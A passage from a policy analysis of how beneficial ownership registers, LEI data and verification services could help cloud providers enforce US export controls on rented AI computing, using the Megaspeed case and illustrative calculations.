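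Comparing a register entry with a cloud provider's customer form tends to catch honest mistakes but miss deliberate concealment. A careless founder may spell a name differently on the two documents, which produces a conflict. Someone who lists another person as the owner to hide their own role has every reason to make sure that person's name, date of birth and address match everywhere.

### An illustrative calculation with 10,000 customers

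The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 corporate customers, and 50 of them are concealing an owner restricted by export controls or sanctions. The provider compares every customer's answers with a register. This exposes 20 percent of the concealers, but the register also wrongly conflicts with the answers of 5 percent of honest customers because of typing errors, old addresses and late updates.

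The provider gets these alarms:

50 × 0.20 = 10 true alarms

9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498 false alarms

Only about 2 percent of the alarms are true. If each alarm took two hours to investigate, staff would spend about 1,000 hours finding ten concealers, assuming they recognized all ten.

The other customers get a clean result. They include 40 concealers and about 9,452 honest customers, so the chance that a customer with a clean result is concealing an owner is:

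40 ÷ (40 + 9,452) ≈ 0.42 percent

Before the search, the chance was 50 in 10,000, or 0.50 percent. A matching entry barely changes it, because most concealers have one too.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Original assumptions | Register exposes 80 percent of concealers | Register conflicts with 0.5 percent of honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 10 | 40 | 10 |
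| False alarms | About 498 | About 498 | About 50 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 2 percent | 7 percent | 17 percent |
| Chance of concealment after a clean result | 0.42 percent | 0.11 percent | 0.40 percent |

If the register exposed 80 percent of concealers, a clean result would cut the chance of concealment by almost four fifths, and the provider could reasonably give it some weight. Reducing careless errors would save a lot of staff time but would hardly make a clean result more reassuring.

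The UK's reform has so far done most about invented people, stolen identities and wrong details. It will raise the detection rate if many people hiding their ownership depend on those methods. If most of them use willing nominees instead, the rate will stay low even when every name on the register is marked as verified. The EU's powers to demand documents and inspect offices address nominees more directly, but they can help only if officials use them.

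The false alarm rate also depends on what the provider treats as a warning. Suppose all 10,000 customers were British and the provider investigated every company that hadn't met its identity requirements. At the November 2026 compliance rate of 88.1 percent, and if honest customers were no better than average, it would have to investigate almost 1,200 honest companies:

9,950 × 0.119 ≈ 1,184

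## Ownership chains that cross borders

A government's register covers only companies formed or registered in its own territory. When a customer's owner is a company in another country, the provider has to search that country's register, under different rules on who must report and who may look. The provider needs each company's name before it can search for it, so one closed register in the middle of a chain can prevent it from tracing the rest, even if every other register is open.

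### Following a chain link by link

Suppose a provider wants to trace the Singapore customer whose majority owner is a Shenzhen company, and starts with only the customer's name.

1. Singapore's ordinary company record, which anyone can buy online for a small fee, lists two shareholders: Ms A with 40 percent and a Cayman Islands company with 60 percent.
2. The Cayman Islands' public record gives that company's directors but not its shareholders. The separate beneficial ownership register covers people with at least 25 percent. Each of the five Shenzhen shareholders has an indirect stake of 20 percent in the Cayman company, so none has to appear because of shareholding. The entry might name only a senior manager.
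3. China's public company database would probably show the Shenzhen company's address and its five shareholders. But the provider doesn't know the company's name, so it has nothing to search for.

The provider's search stops one company short of the ultimate parent, although that parent's own record is public. If the Shenzhen company had held its 60 percent directly, the first search would have found it. Honest groups often add Cayman companies for tax reasons or to attract foreign investors, so the gap in the chain isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

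Singapore's beneficial ownership register wouldn't fill the gap, because only authorities can see it and the customer's entry could name just Ms A.

### Nine places that matter for computing power

The November 2026 export rule extended the headquarters test to rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS saw a risk that chips sent there would be diverted. Shipments to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must report them. An exporter may therefore have to trace a buyer in Malaysia to its ultimate parent to find out whether that parent is American, as well as whether it is Chinese.

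Hong Kong counts as part of China under these controls. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands (BVI) matter because many groups put holding companies there. Alibaba's listed parent, for example, is a Cayman company with its headquarters in Hangzhou.

The table shows the rules in these nine places as they stood in 2025.

| Place | Ownership threshold | Who holds the ownership data | Could a foreign cloud provider see it? | Does the ordinary company record show shareholders? |
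|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | More than 25 percent | The company and the company registry, ACRA | No | Yes, for a fee |
| Malaysia | At least 20 percent | The company and the Companies Commission | No general access | Yes, for a fee |
| Indonesia | More than 25 percent | The Ministry of Law | Perhaps, on request | Yes, for a fee |
| Thailand | No central register | No single body | No register to search | Yes, on request |
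| Brazil | More than 25 percent | The federal tax authority | No | For limited companies, but generally not corporations |
| Hong Kong | More than 25 percent | Each company | No | Yes, for a fee |
| Mainland China | At least 25 percent | The central bank | No | Generally, for limited companies |
| Cayman Islands | At least 25 percent | The company's service provider and a government authority | Only with a legitimate interest | No |
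| British Virgin Islands | At least 10 percent | The Registrar of Corporate Affairs | Not yet; the government planned legitimate-interest access | No |

None of the nine offered foreign companies an open search like the UK's. Indonesia came closest. A 2018 presidential regulation lets people request ownership information under the country's freedom-of-information law, but that law gives rights to Indonesian citizens and organizations, so a US provider might have to apply through a local subsidiary.

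In 2025, the Cayman Islands gave people with a legitimate interest access to beneficial ownership data. A potential business relationship with the company can qualify, but the applicant must want the data for fighting money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing. A cloud provider that only wants to comply with a US export rule would have the same difficulty as in the EU.

Differences in thresholds create gaps too. A person who holds 22 percent of a company would count as an owner in Malaysia or the BVI, but not in Singapore or Hong Kong on shareholding alone. If the Shenzhen company had used a BVI holding company instead of a Cayman one, all five of its shareholders would have passed the BVI's 10 percent threshold. An investigator could then have read the entry in 2025, though the provider still couldn't have.

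Hong Kong has no central database of beneficial owners. Since 2018, each company has kept its own register of significant controllers and must show it to law enforcement officers who ask. Mainland China began collecting ownership data centrally in November 2024, under rules from its central bank and its market regulator. Chinese banks may consult that data when they check customers, but foreign cloud providers have no right to do so.

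The last column is the most encouraging for the headquarters test, which depends on parent companies. A provider can usually find the next company up in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Hong Kong, where ordinary records name corporate shareholders. It can't trace the chain further when the next company is in the Cayman Islands or the BVI. Since June 2025, Singapore has also required companies to tell ACRA which directors and shareholders are nominees. The public can see that somebody is a nominee, but only authorities can see who nominated them.

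### Megaspeed's owners

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented case of doubtful ownership in the computing trade. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two years. US officials have been investigating who really owns it and whether it helped Chinese companies get around export controls.

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to business filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that it was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments.

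Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, describes two sales of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold it to Huang Le Limited, a BVI company. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, controlled the buyer and ran Megaspeed. In November 2023, Huang Le Limited sold Megaspeed to a shell company belonging to a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

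The shell company, Swiftdata, was only weeks old at the time. ACRA records show that it owns all 10 million Megaspeed shares and that Tan is the sole director of both companies (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*).

These sales mattered legally because the headquarters test already applied to chip shipments when Megaspeed started buying in 2024. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team concluded, correctly on paper, that a company based outside China wholly owned Megaspeed, "with no China shareholders".

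#### Reasons for doubt

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 800 times as much:

4,600,000,000 ÷ 5,700,000 ≈ 807

Its assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, according to Liang, and its liabilities rose to almost the same amount, so it had evidently funded nearly all of its assets with money it owed to others. The auditors gave a clean opinion on its financial statements, but an audit opinion doesn't certify who controls a company.

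Swiftdata had no visible office. At its 2025 registered address, reporters found a professional services firm whose staff didn't know how to reach Tan. In April 2026, Swiftdata changed its registered address to a unit that an interior design firm had occupied for more than four years. The design firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata. Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the design firm have the same company secretary, which may explain the shared address.

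Alice Huang's role is also hard to reconcile with the public record. Filings list her as a director only from March to November 2023. But Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments described her as Megaspeed's chief executive when officials interviewed her in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. A provider that relied on the list of directors in 2024 would have missed the person who, by the US government's account, was running the company.

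Even a search for the owner's name could have gone wrong. Liang spells it Tan Yong Pong, AsiaOne spells it Tan Yong Peng, and The New York Times calls him James Tan. AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a family member believed the owner was in China.

The combination of a new shell company, a recent Chinese parent and billions of dollars from an unknown source would have justified asking for proof of who paid for Tan's shares and who gave the instructions. None of this proves that Tan holds the shares for somebody else. Nobody has publicly identified another owner, and real founders also use registered-address services and borrow heavily.

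#### What the companies and authorities said

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites several times and reported no evidence of diversion.

US officials were less satisfied. An inspector who visited a Malaysian data center in September 2024 found some of the Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which worried officials because a smuggler can show inspectors the goods and ship them on later. The New York Times reported that officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

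Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies on the Entity List. In its notice, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Five days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang (*Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Her link to the site doesn't establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

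Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since October 2025 over suspected breaches of local law. The government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its authorities may have no reason to open their ownership files for a violation of US law alone. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking for illegal re-exports and denies having cleared the company, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026).

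The data center operators that rented space to Megaspeed were the companies closest to a cloud provider's position. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, told lenders in February 2026 that it had replaced Megaspeed with another tenant, but gave no reason (Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026)). Another operator, DayOne, dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, only after the blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). By then, press reports had been questioning Megaspeed's ownership for more than a year.

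#### What a register could have shown

| Question about Megaspeed | Could an ownership register have answered it? |
|---|---|
| Who holds its shares? | Yes; Singapore's ordinary company record names Swiftdata |
| Who owns Swiftdata? | Yes; ownership documents name Tan |
| Who owned Megaspeed before? | Partly; past records lead to Huang Le Limited, but the BVI ownership register was closed |
| Does Tan hold the shares for somebody else? | Only if the company had reported it, and only to authorities |
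| Who paid for the chips? | No |
| Who used the chips, and did any go to China? | No |

Reporters answered the first two questions from ordinary company records, which they found without special access. Opening Singapore's beneficial ownership register would have revealed more only if Megaspeed had reported an owner other than Tan. That is possible, but a company that wanted to hide its owner from Nvidia would have had little reason to name that person to the government.

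Megaspeed's share history may have been more revealing than the identity of its current owner. A provider that checked that history in early 2024 could have learned that the company had belonged to a Chinese group until less than a year before and had since changed owners again.

Megaspeed had affiliates in five countries, including the United States and Australia, but the blacklisting notice named none in those two. If the 50 percent rule returns as planned in January 2027, suppliers will need Australian company records to find out whether it covers the Australian affiliate. AsiaOne reports that the same man, then 29, was listed as the only officer of the US and Australian affiliates and as a director of the three in Asia. An investigator could use his name to connect the companies.

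### When the customer's identity was known

Alibaba didn't have to hide that it was a customer of Megaspeed. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed contracts in its own name and used a registered address in a building that Alibaba leases.

Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the report and gives the total in Singapore dollars, describes two of the largest entries. Apex paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and placed a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both transactions amended an existing agreement to supply computing power from overseas data centers. The records don't show who ultimately used the computing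 power or that any hardware reached China.

Outsiders could identify Megaspeed's primary customer. The research firm SemiAnalysis named it as Alibaba in a review of cloud providers (Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*), and a Megaspeed human resources manager had told The New York Times that most of the company's clients were Chinese.

An ownership register would not have prevented these deals, because for most of this period US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China. The arrangement could be illegal if Megaspeed bought the chips on behalf of a Chinese company, but that depends on contracts and payments, not on who owns Apex. Alibaba disputes the blacklisting of Apex in November 2026 and says the subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

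The most informative public record concerned debt. Malaysian corporate records show that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex in June 2024, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026.

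The investment firm Culper Research had drawn attention to this link in May, alleging that Alibaba might have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper stood to gain from the allegation because it had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, but the pledge itself is in official records. A customer that pays in advance may reasonably want security, and a pledge doesn't make Apex an owner. But unlike the share register, the pledge shows whose money was at stake.

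#### The same rental under the new rule

Since November 2026, it has mattered that Apex's parent, Alibaba, has its headquarters in China, because Apex therefore meets the headquarters test. Even if each of the 615 systems held only eight chips, as a common type of AI server does, they would hold 4,920 in total, more than six times the roughly 760 H100s needed to reach the threshold. The agreements cover capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so data centers that were already serving Apex would need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue.

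A provider dealing directly with Apex could identify the company's parent from ordinary corporate records. The Entity List notice would help less, because it blocks Apex by name without mentioning Alibaba.

A data center operator one step further away has a harder task. It rents space to Megaspeed, Megaspeed rents computing power to Apex, and Apex belongs to Alibaba. Perfect ownership records for Megaspeed would lead the operator to Swiftdata and Tan but not to Apex, because Apex is Megaspeed's customer, not its owner. To find Alibaba, the operator has to ask Megaspeed who uses the chips.

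The chip supplier in the case also had a known owner. Megaspeed got most of its chips from Aivres, a California company that the data firm WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023, but legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it was an American company. The rules at the time did not automatically restrict Aivres because of its link to Inspur.

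### Structures that defeat an open register

Better access to registers would help a provider discover relationships like these, but it would not reveal every owner who wants to stay hidden. Someone like Daniel can arrange his control over a company so that an open register lists the wrong person or no one. Some of these arrangements require a false report, but others can leave him out even when the report is accurate.

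#### Several nominees

Clara may attract attention as the sole owner of a company that has just ordered four thousand chips, so Daniel could instead spread the shares among five nominees with 20 percent each. Because none of them reaches a 25 percent threshold, the company could report that it has no owner by shareholding, and nobody would examine the nominees.

The report would still be false if Daniel instructs all five, because their shares count as his. But a reader of the register cannot tell this company from one with five genuine partners. The provider would have to look for signs outside the entry, such as five shareholders who paid from the same bank account.

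#### Small stakes and long chains

Real owners can also stay below the reporting threshold. For example, four relatives who each hold 24 percent of a company together own 96 percent of it. Some countries, including the UK, treat people who have agreed to vote together as one holder, but relatives can usually coordinate their votes without a written agreement.

Long chains have a similar effect because majority control survives each step while the percentage shrinks. Suppose Daniel owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of a second, and so on. He can outvote everyone else at each level. His indirect stake, calculated by multiplication, is:

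| Companies in the chain | Daniel's indirect stake in the last one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 percent |
| 2 | 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 26 percent |
| 3 | 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 13 percent |
| 4 | 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 7 percent |

With three companies, Daniel falls below the usual 25 percent threshold, and with four he falls below even the BVI's 10 percent. A register that also tests for control should still identify him if the company applies the test honestly, but a provider that only multiplies percentages will miss him.

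#### Trusts

In a trust, a trustee holds assets for the benefit of other people. If Daniel put his shares in Birch into a trust, the trustee would become Birch's legal owner. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides which beneficiaries receive money and when, so no beneficiary has a fixed percentage that a company could compare with a threshold.

Many registers ask for everyone who has a role in a trust, including the settlor who put the assets in and any protector who can replace the trustee. That works when the person who controls the trust has a formal role. But that person could give up every formal power and send the trustee a private letter of wishes, which isn't binding but which trustees often follow. In its 2026 sanctions ruling on T Trust, the EU court recognized that influence can be informal in this way. A court can hear evidence of such influence, but a company can leave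 it out of its register entry.

#### Control by contract

Daniel doesn't need shares if contracts give him what he wants. He could lend Alder the money for its chips on terms that let him approve every large purchase, or hold an option to buy the whole company for one dollar. A management agreement could let his firm appoint the staff.

Large companies use such contracts openly. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so Alibaba and other groups with offshore parents have used variable interest entities. Chinese citizens or companies hold the shares in the local business, while contracts give the offshore group control and most of the profits. The parent is listed on a stock exchange, so it has to disclose these contracts to investors. A private group could reverse the arrangement, with a Singaporean holding all the shares in a Singapore company and a Chinese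 company controlling it by contract.

In principle, most definitions of a beneficial owner cover control by contract. But the controller in that example is a company, and if it has many small shareholders, there may be no individual to report. The entry could then accurately name the Singaporean as the only owner by shareholding.

The simplest contract for Daniel would be an ordinary rental agreement. If Alder has a genuine independent owner and resells its computing power to Daniel, Alder's register entry can be complete and correct in every country even though Daniel decides what the chips run.

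## Four ways to use register data in a customer check

A register entry can serve as one piece of evidence in a wider check, though no register would show that Alder resells its computing power to Daniel. A cloud provider could get that evidence in four ways. The customer could supply a certified extract, the provider could search the register, the register's operator could confirm or reject the owners that the customer named, or a government agency could run the whole check and return a decision. All four rely on the same entries, so none will catch a customer that names the same false owner to everyone, unless the agency has other evidence.

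### A certified extract from the customer

1. The provider asks the customer for an extract that is no more than a few days old.
2. The customer orders it from the registry, which adds an electronic signature.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the owners with those on the order form.

The provider sees the whole entry, and the registry doesn't learn who wanted it. The signature prevents forgery, but the extract can go out of date, because Birch could order it on Monday and change owners on Tuesday. The provider could narrow that gap by asking for a second extract just before the rental starts. The method doesn't work with the US register, because a provider can't confirm that a company's copy of its own filing is genuine.

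### A search by the provider

The provider enters the company's name and registration number in the register's search and receives the company's entry. Unlike the other methods, a search doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation, and it can reveal an owner the customer left out. It is free and takes minutes in the UK, but in most EU countries the provider must first show a legitimate interest.

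A provider with many foreign customers would probably buy data instead. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that chip exporters use commercial platforms to trace high-risk buyers' links to restricted companies. They rate such enhanced checks as only moderately effective, partly because a platform with old or incomplete data can miss an owner behind a complex ownership structure. They suggest that BIS may eventually need to accredit the platforms.

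Linking one database to another can also introduce errors. Tesseract Academy's *Open research, August 2026* (2026) describes a US register that gave an investment fund the identification code of its adviser, and another that gave a bank the code of its holding company. A provider that confused a customer with its parent could get the headquarters test wrong, so it should open the original record before acting on a purchased report.

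### A match-only check

In a match-only check, the provider submits the company's registration number and the names and birth dates of its declared owners. The register's operator says only whether these details match the register's entry. If Alder had reported Daniel to the register but named Clara to the provider, the answer would be "no match". The provider would know that something was wrong without learning Daniel's name.

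No ownership register discussed so far offers this service, but there are working precedents in banking.

#### Social Security numbers

Since June 2020, US financial institutions have been able to check customers' details against Social Security records. With a person's written consent, a bank submits their name, birth date and Social Security number and receives a yes or no answer on whether they match the records. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2024) found that the service had cost about $62 million by September 2023, and that user fees had covered only 40 percent of that because fewer institutions joined than expected.

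Ten of the 16 industry participants GAO interviewed said the yes-or-no answer limited the service's usefulness. A "no" could mean fraud, a typing error or a different version of somebody's name. One participant limited its use of the service because false alarms could make it turn away legitimate customers.

Officials worried that more detailed answers would help fraudsters learn how much misspelling the system tolerates. The agency now lists the details that failed to match when it answers "no", according to the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*.

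#### Bank transfers in euros

Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 9, 2025. Before a transfer, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account number. The answer is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible", according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025).

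Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that the Latvian central bank's version handled 57.4 million requests in about five months. In a survey, 68 percent of Latvians said they had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers.

Early results from Luxembourg, which the banking association ABBL published, were:

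| Answer | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Match | 60 percent |
| Close match | 19 percent |
| No match | 14 percent |
| Verification not possible | 7 percent |

France did about as well, with a full or partial match in 80 percent of 180 million transactions, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*.

Most bank transfers are honest, so most of the "no match" answers in Luxembourg were presumably false alarms. If an ownership check failed as often, the provider with 10,000 customers would have to investigate almost 1,400 honest ones, compared with about 500 in the earlier example:

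9,950 × 0.14 ≈ 1,393

An ownership check should do better than that, because a company can copy its owners' details from their passports, while people often type a payee's name from memory.

#### Designing one for owners

In an ownership check, the operator should compare the complete list of owners, because Alder could otherwise declare one real owner, leave out Daniel and still get a match. The operator should also distinguish "no match" from "no record", since many companies lawfully have no entry.

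It should also limit repeated attempts, or a provider could keep guessing names until one matched. Close matches need care too. When a payer gets a name nearly right, PKO Bank Polski sends the payer's bank the account holder's full name, according to its *Safer euro payments* (2026). That helps the payer, but a match-only ownership check is supposed to keep names private.

### A government check

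The provider could instead send the customer's declaration and the size of its order to an agency such as BIS. Officials would compare this information with ownership registers, export records and intelligence, then clear the customer, ask for more information or tell the provider that the deal needs a license. They could also spot when the same person is behind customers at several cloud companies, which no single provider could see.

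US gun sales work similarly. A licensed dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI or a state agency, which tells the dealer to proceed, wait or refuse the sale but doesn't give the reason.

Export controls already include some government vetting. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS can approve a data center in advance so that American exporters can ship chips there without a separate license for each order. Applicants for certain chip licenses must also give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China and some other countries. But neither procedure gives a cloud provider a quick answer about a new customer.

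BIS would struggle to provide one. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. They favor having companies do the checks and file a standard form with BIS. Software would compare the forms with license and shipment records to find customers whose forms were missing, and officials would review the high-risk cases.

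A secret decision is also hard to correct. If officials confused Ms A with a sanctioned person of the same name, her company might lose its computing power without learning why. The government would need to let the company appeal and set a deadline for deciding the appeal.

### How the four compare

| | Certified extract | Provider's search | Match-only check | Government check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
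| Privacy | Provider sees the entry | Provider sees the entry | Provider learns little beyond the answer | Provider sees only the decision, but the agency sees the provider's customers |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Minutes if open; weeks in some EU countries | Seconds, once somebody has built it | Probably days or longer |
| Cost | A small fee | From nothing to a commercial subscription | Expensive to build, cheap to run | Mostly officials' time |
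| Legal change | None where registries issue extracts | None for open registers; an act of Congress for the US one | An act of Congress in the US; in the EU, probably new rules | BIS would need access to the register and authority to run the checks |
| Risk of alerting a suspect | The customer knows about the check | Low, though some EU owners can ask who searched | The customer knows if its consent is necessary, but needn't learn the result | Low until a refusal |
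| Who suffers from a wrong answer | Mainly the provider | Mainly the provider | The provider, or an honest customer it turns away | An honest customer if refused; the provider if cleared, unless the law protects it |

In the banking precedents, the organization that returns the answer doesn't take responsibility for the decision. PKO's notice leaves the decision to the payer, and the Social Security Administration's *eCBSV User Agreement* warns that a result "does not provide proof or confirmation of identity". Any law that creates an ownership check should settle in advance who is responsible. It would be fair to protect a provider that relied on a false entry after a proper check, but not one that ignored other warning signs.

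A search is the best choice when a register is open because it shows the full entry. If privacy rules keep the register closed, a match-only check would provide much of the benefit while revealing the least information.

### Evidence about the ultimate parent

None of the four methods can identify an ultimate parent that the register doesn't record. For that, a provider needs evidence about companies.

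#### Group accounts and stock exchange filings

A parent company's group accounts combine its finances with those of the companies it controls. A provider can start with the customer's own audited accounts, because international accounting standards require them to name the company's parent and, if different, its ultimate controlling party. The Singapore customer's accounts should therefore name a company above it, even though the Cayman Islands doesn't publish shareholders. A new company like Alder won't have accounts yet.

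If the parent is publicly traded, its annual report usually gives the address of its main offices and names its important subsidiaries, though it may leave out a small or recent one. The Shenzhen company in the example may not be publicly traded, in which case the provider would have to ask the customer for the group accounts.

#### Legal entity identifiers

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organization worldwide. Many financial regulators require one. Anyone can look up an LEI for free and see the holder's legal name, registered address and headquarters address. The record also has fields for the holder's direct and ultimate parents, so it comes closer to providing what the headquarters test needs than any ownership register does.

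Few records name a parent, however. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), from the foundation that manages the system, counts 3.23 million entities that had reported on their parents by the end of June 2026. Their answers about the ultimate parent were:

| Answer | Share of entities |
|---|---|
| It has an LEI | 4 percent |
| It doesn't have an LEI | 4 percent |
| There is no ultimate parent under the system's definition | 88 percent |
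| The information is not public | 4 percent |

So about 260,000 entities reported an ultimate parent, and only half of those parents had an LEI that a user could follow to another record. For that half, GLEIF classes 52 percent of the links as fully corroborated and 42 percent as resting only on what the entity supplied. Only about 2 percent of all the entities therefore have a fully corroborated link to an ultimate parent:

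0.04 × 0.52 ≈ 0.02

A report of "no ultimate parent" can also be misleading. The *User Survey on Level 2 Data*, from the system's regulatory overseers (ROC), explains that the system defines a parent by accounting consolidation. The ultimate parent is the highest company that prepares group accounts including the entity, and applicants must supply those accounts as evidence, according to the registration agent LEI Worldwide. If the Shenzhen company prepared no group accounts, the Singapore customer could truthfully report that it had no ultimate parent. BIS hasn't defined "ultimate parent" for the headquarters test, so it might disagree.

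Some records are also old. Holders are supposed to renew their LEI every year, when the issuer rechecks the data, but only 62 percent of all LEIs were in good standing in June 2026. The data is weakest for China, the country that matters most for the headquarters test, which had the highest non-renewal rate, at 97.8 percent.

An LEI record that names a Chinese parent is a strong reason to stop and ask questions, but a provider can learn very little from one that names no parent.

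### A procedure for a large rental

A provider can't do this much work for every customer, so it needs a threshold. Egan and Heim wanted providers to monitor customers' use and start the full check before a customer reached the limit. Under the November 2026 export rule, a provider could start at half the limit, which is 6,000,000 TPP, or about 380 H100s. Smaller customers would get only basic identity and sanctions checks unless something looked wrong.

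Suppose the Singapore customer asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a data center in Malaysia. That is about 31.6 million TPP, so the full procedure applies.

1. **Declaration.** The customer names its beneficial owners, every company above it, the size of each stake, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It also discloses any nominees and says whether it will resell the computing power. Avellar and Grunewald would collect much of the same information from high-risk chip buyers, along with the names of directors and the intended use. A director signs the declaration and promises to report changes.
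2. **Register check.** The provider looks up each company in ordinary company records, LEI data and any ownership register it may use, and screens every name against US restricted-party lists. As before, the search stops at the Cayman company and its 60 percent stake.
3. **Resolution of conflicts.** The provider asks the customer to explain any gap or contradiction by a fixed date. It should ask open questions, such as "Who owns the other 60 percent?", and not reveal what it has already found.
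4. **Further evidence.** The customer supplies its audited accounts and the Cayman company's shareholder list, certified by the firm that administers that company. If the provider suspected a nominee, it would also ask who paid for the shares, who votes them and where the rental money comes from.
5. **Decision.** Somebody outside the sales team decides and records the reasons. The evidence leads to a parent in Shenzhen, so the rental can't go ahead without a license.
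6. **Recheck.** If the provider accepts a customer, it repeats the check when ownership changes, when the customer renews or greatly expands its order, and at least once a year. A payment from an unfamiliar company should also trigger a recheck.

Avellar and Grunewald caution that customer checks work before a sale but can't serve as continuing monitoring. That is a bigger problem for companies that sell chips than for those that rent them out, because a cloud provider stays in contact with its customer and can suspend the service if the contract allows it.

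The procedure would have been much harder to carry out if the same customer had been dishonest. If it had declared that a Singaporean nominee owned the Cayman company and supplied a matching shareholder list, the paperwork would have been consistent. The provider's best chance of detecting the lie would then have been to ask where the money came from, because a nominee with no visible wealth can't easily explain how he financed a rental of 2,000 chips.

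### What to conclude from the result

**A match** means only that the customer gave the provider and the register the same information. The named owner could still be a nominee and the customer could still have a Chinese parent, so the provider shouldn't skip any later step because of a match.

**A mismatch** is usually a mistake, and the provider should ask about it before refusing the order. A share transfer dated last week would explain an old name on the register. If the customer left out an owner and can't say why, the provider should hold the order. It can't ignore the problem, because BIS's guidance forbids companies to "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information.

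**No record** means different things in different registers. American companies normally have no record, since the Treasury exempted them all from reporting. A British company that has existed for a year should have one, so a missing record needs an explanation. If the register is closed or doesn't cover the customer, the provider has learned nothing and has to rely on other evidence.

### Whether cloud providers should get access

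The first argument for giving providers access is that they can refuse a customer before the computing begins, while investigators usually arrive afterwards. Providers also have the order, the payment details and the customer's own account of its ownership, and a register would give them an independent record to compare these with. To avoid a mismatch, a customer that lied to the provider would have to tell the government the same lie, which can be a crime.

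Opponents can point to the cost of building a service for so few users. The Social Security check cost about $31 million to develop. If a match-only ownership service cost the same and handled 10,000 cloud customers a year for five years, development alone would come to $616 per check:

30,800,000 ÷ (5 × 10,000) = 616

Banks with small volumes pay about 51 cents for each Social Security check. But $616 is trivial compared with a rental worth millions of dollars, so cost is a good reason to limit the service to large orders rather than not build it. Opening the service to banks would also spread the cost.

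Providers might not use it, though. Businesses that send banks many payments in one file can opt out of the euro payee check, and according to Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee*, they did so for 80 percent of ordinary transfer files in January 2026. Many of them were probably paying suppliers and staff they already knew, but a cloud company eager to close a deal could find similar reasons to skip an optional check.

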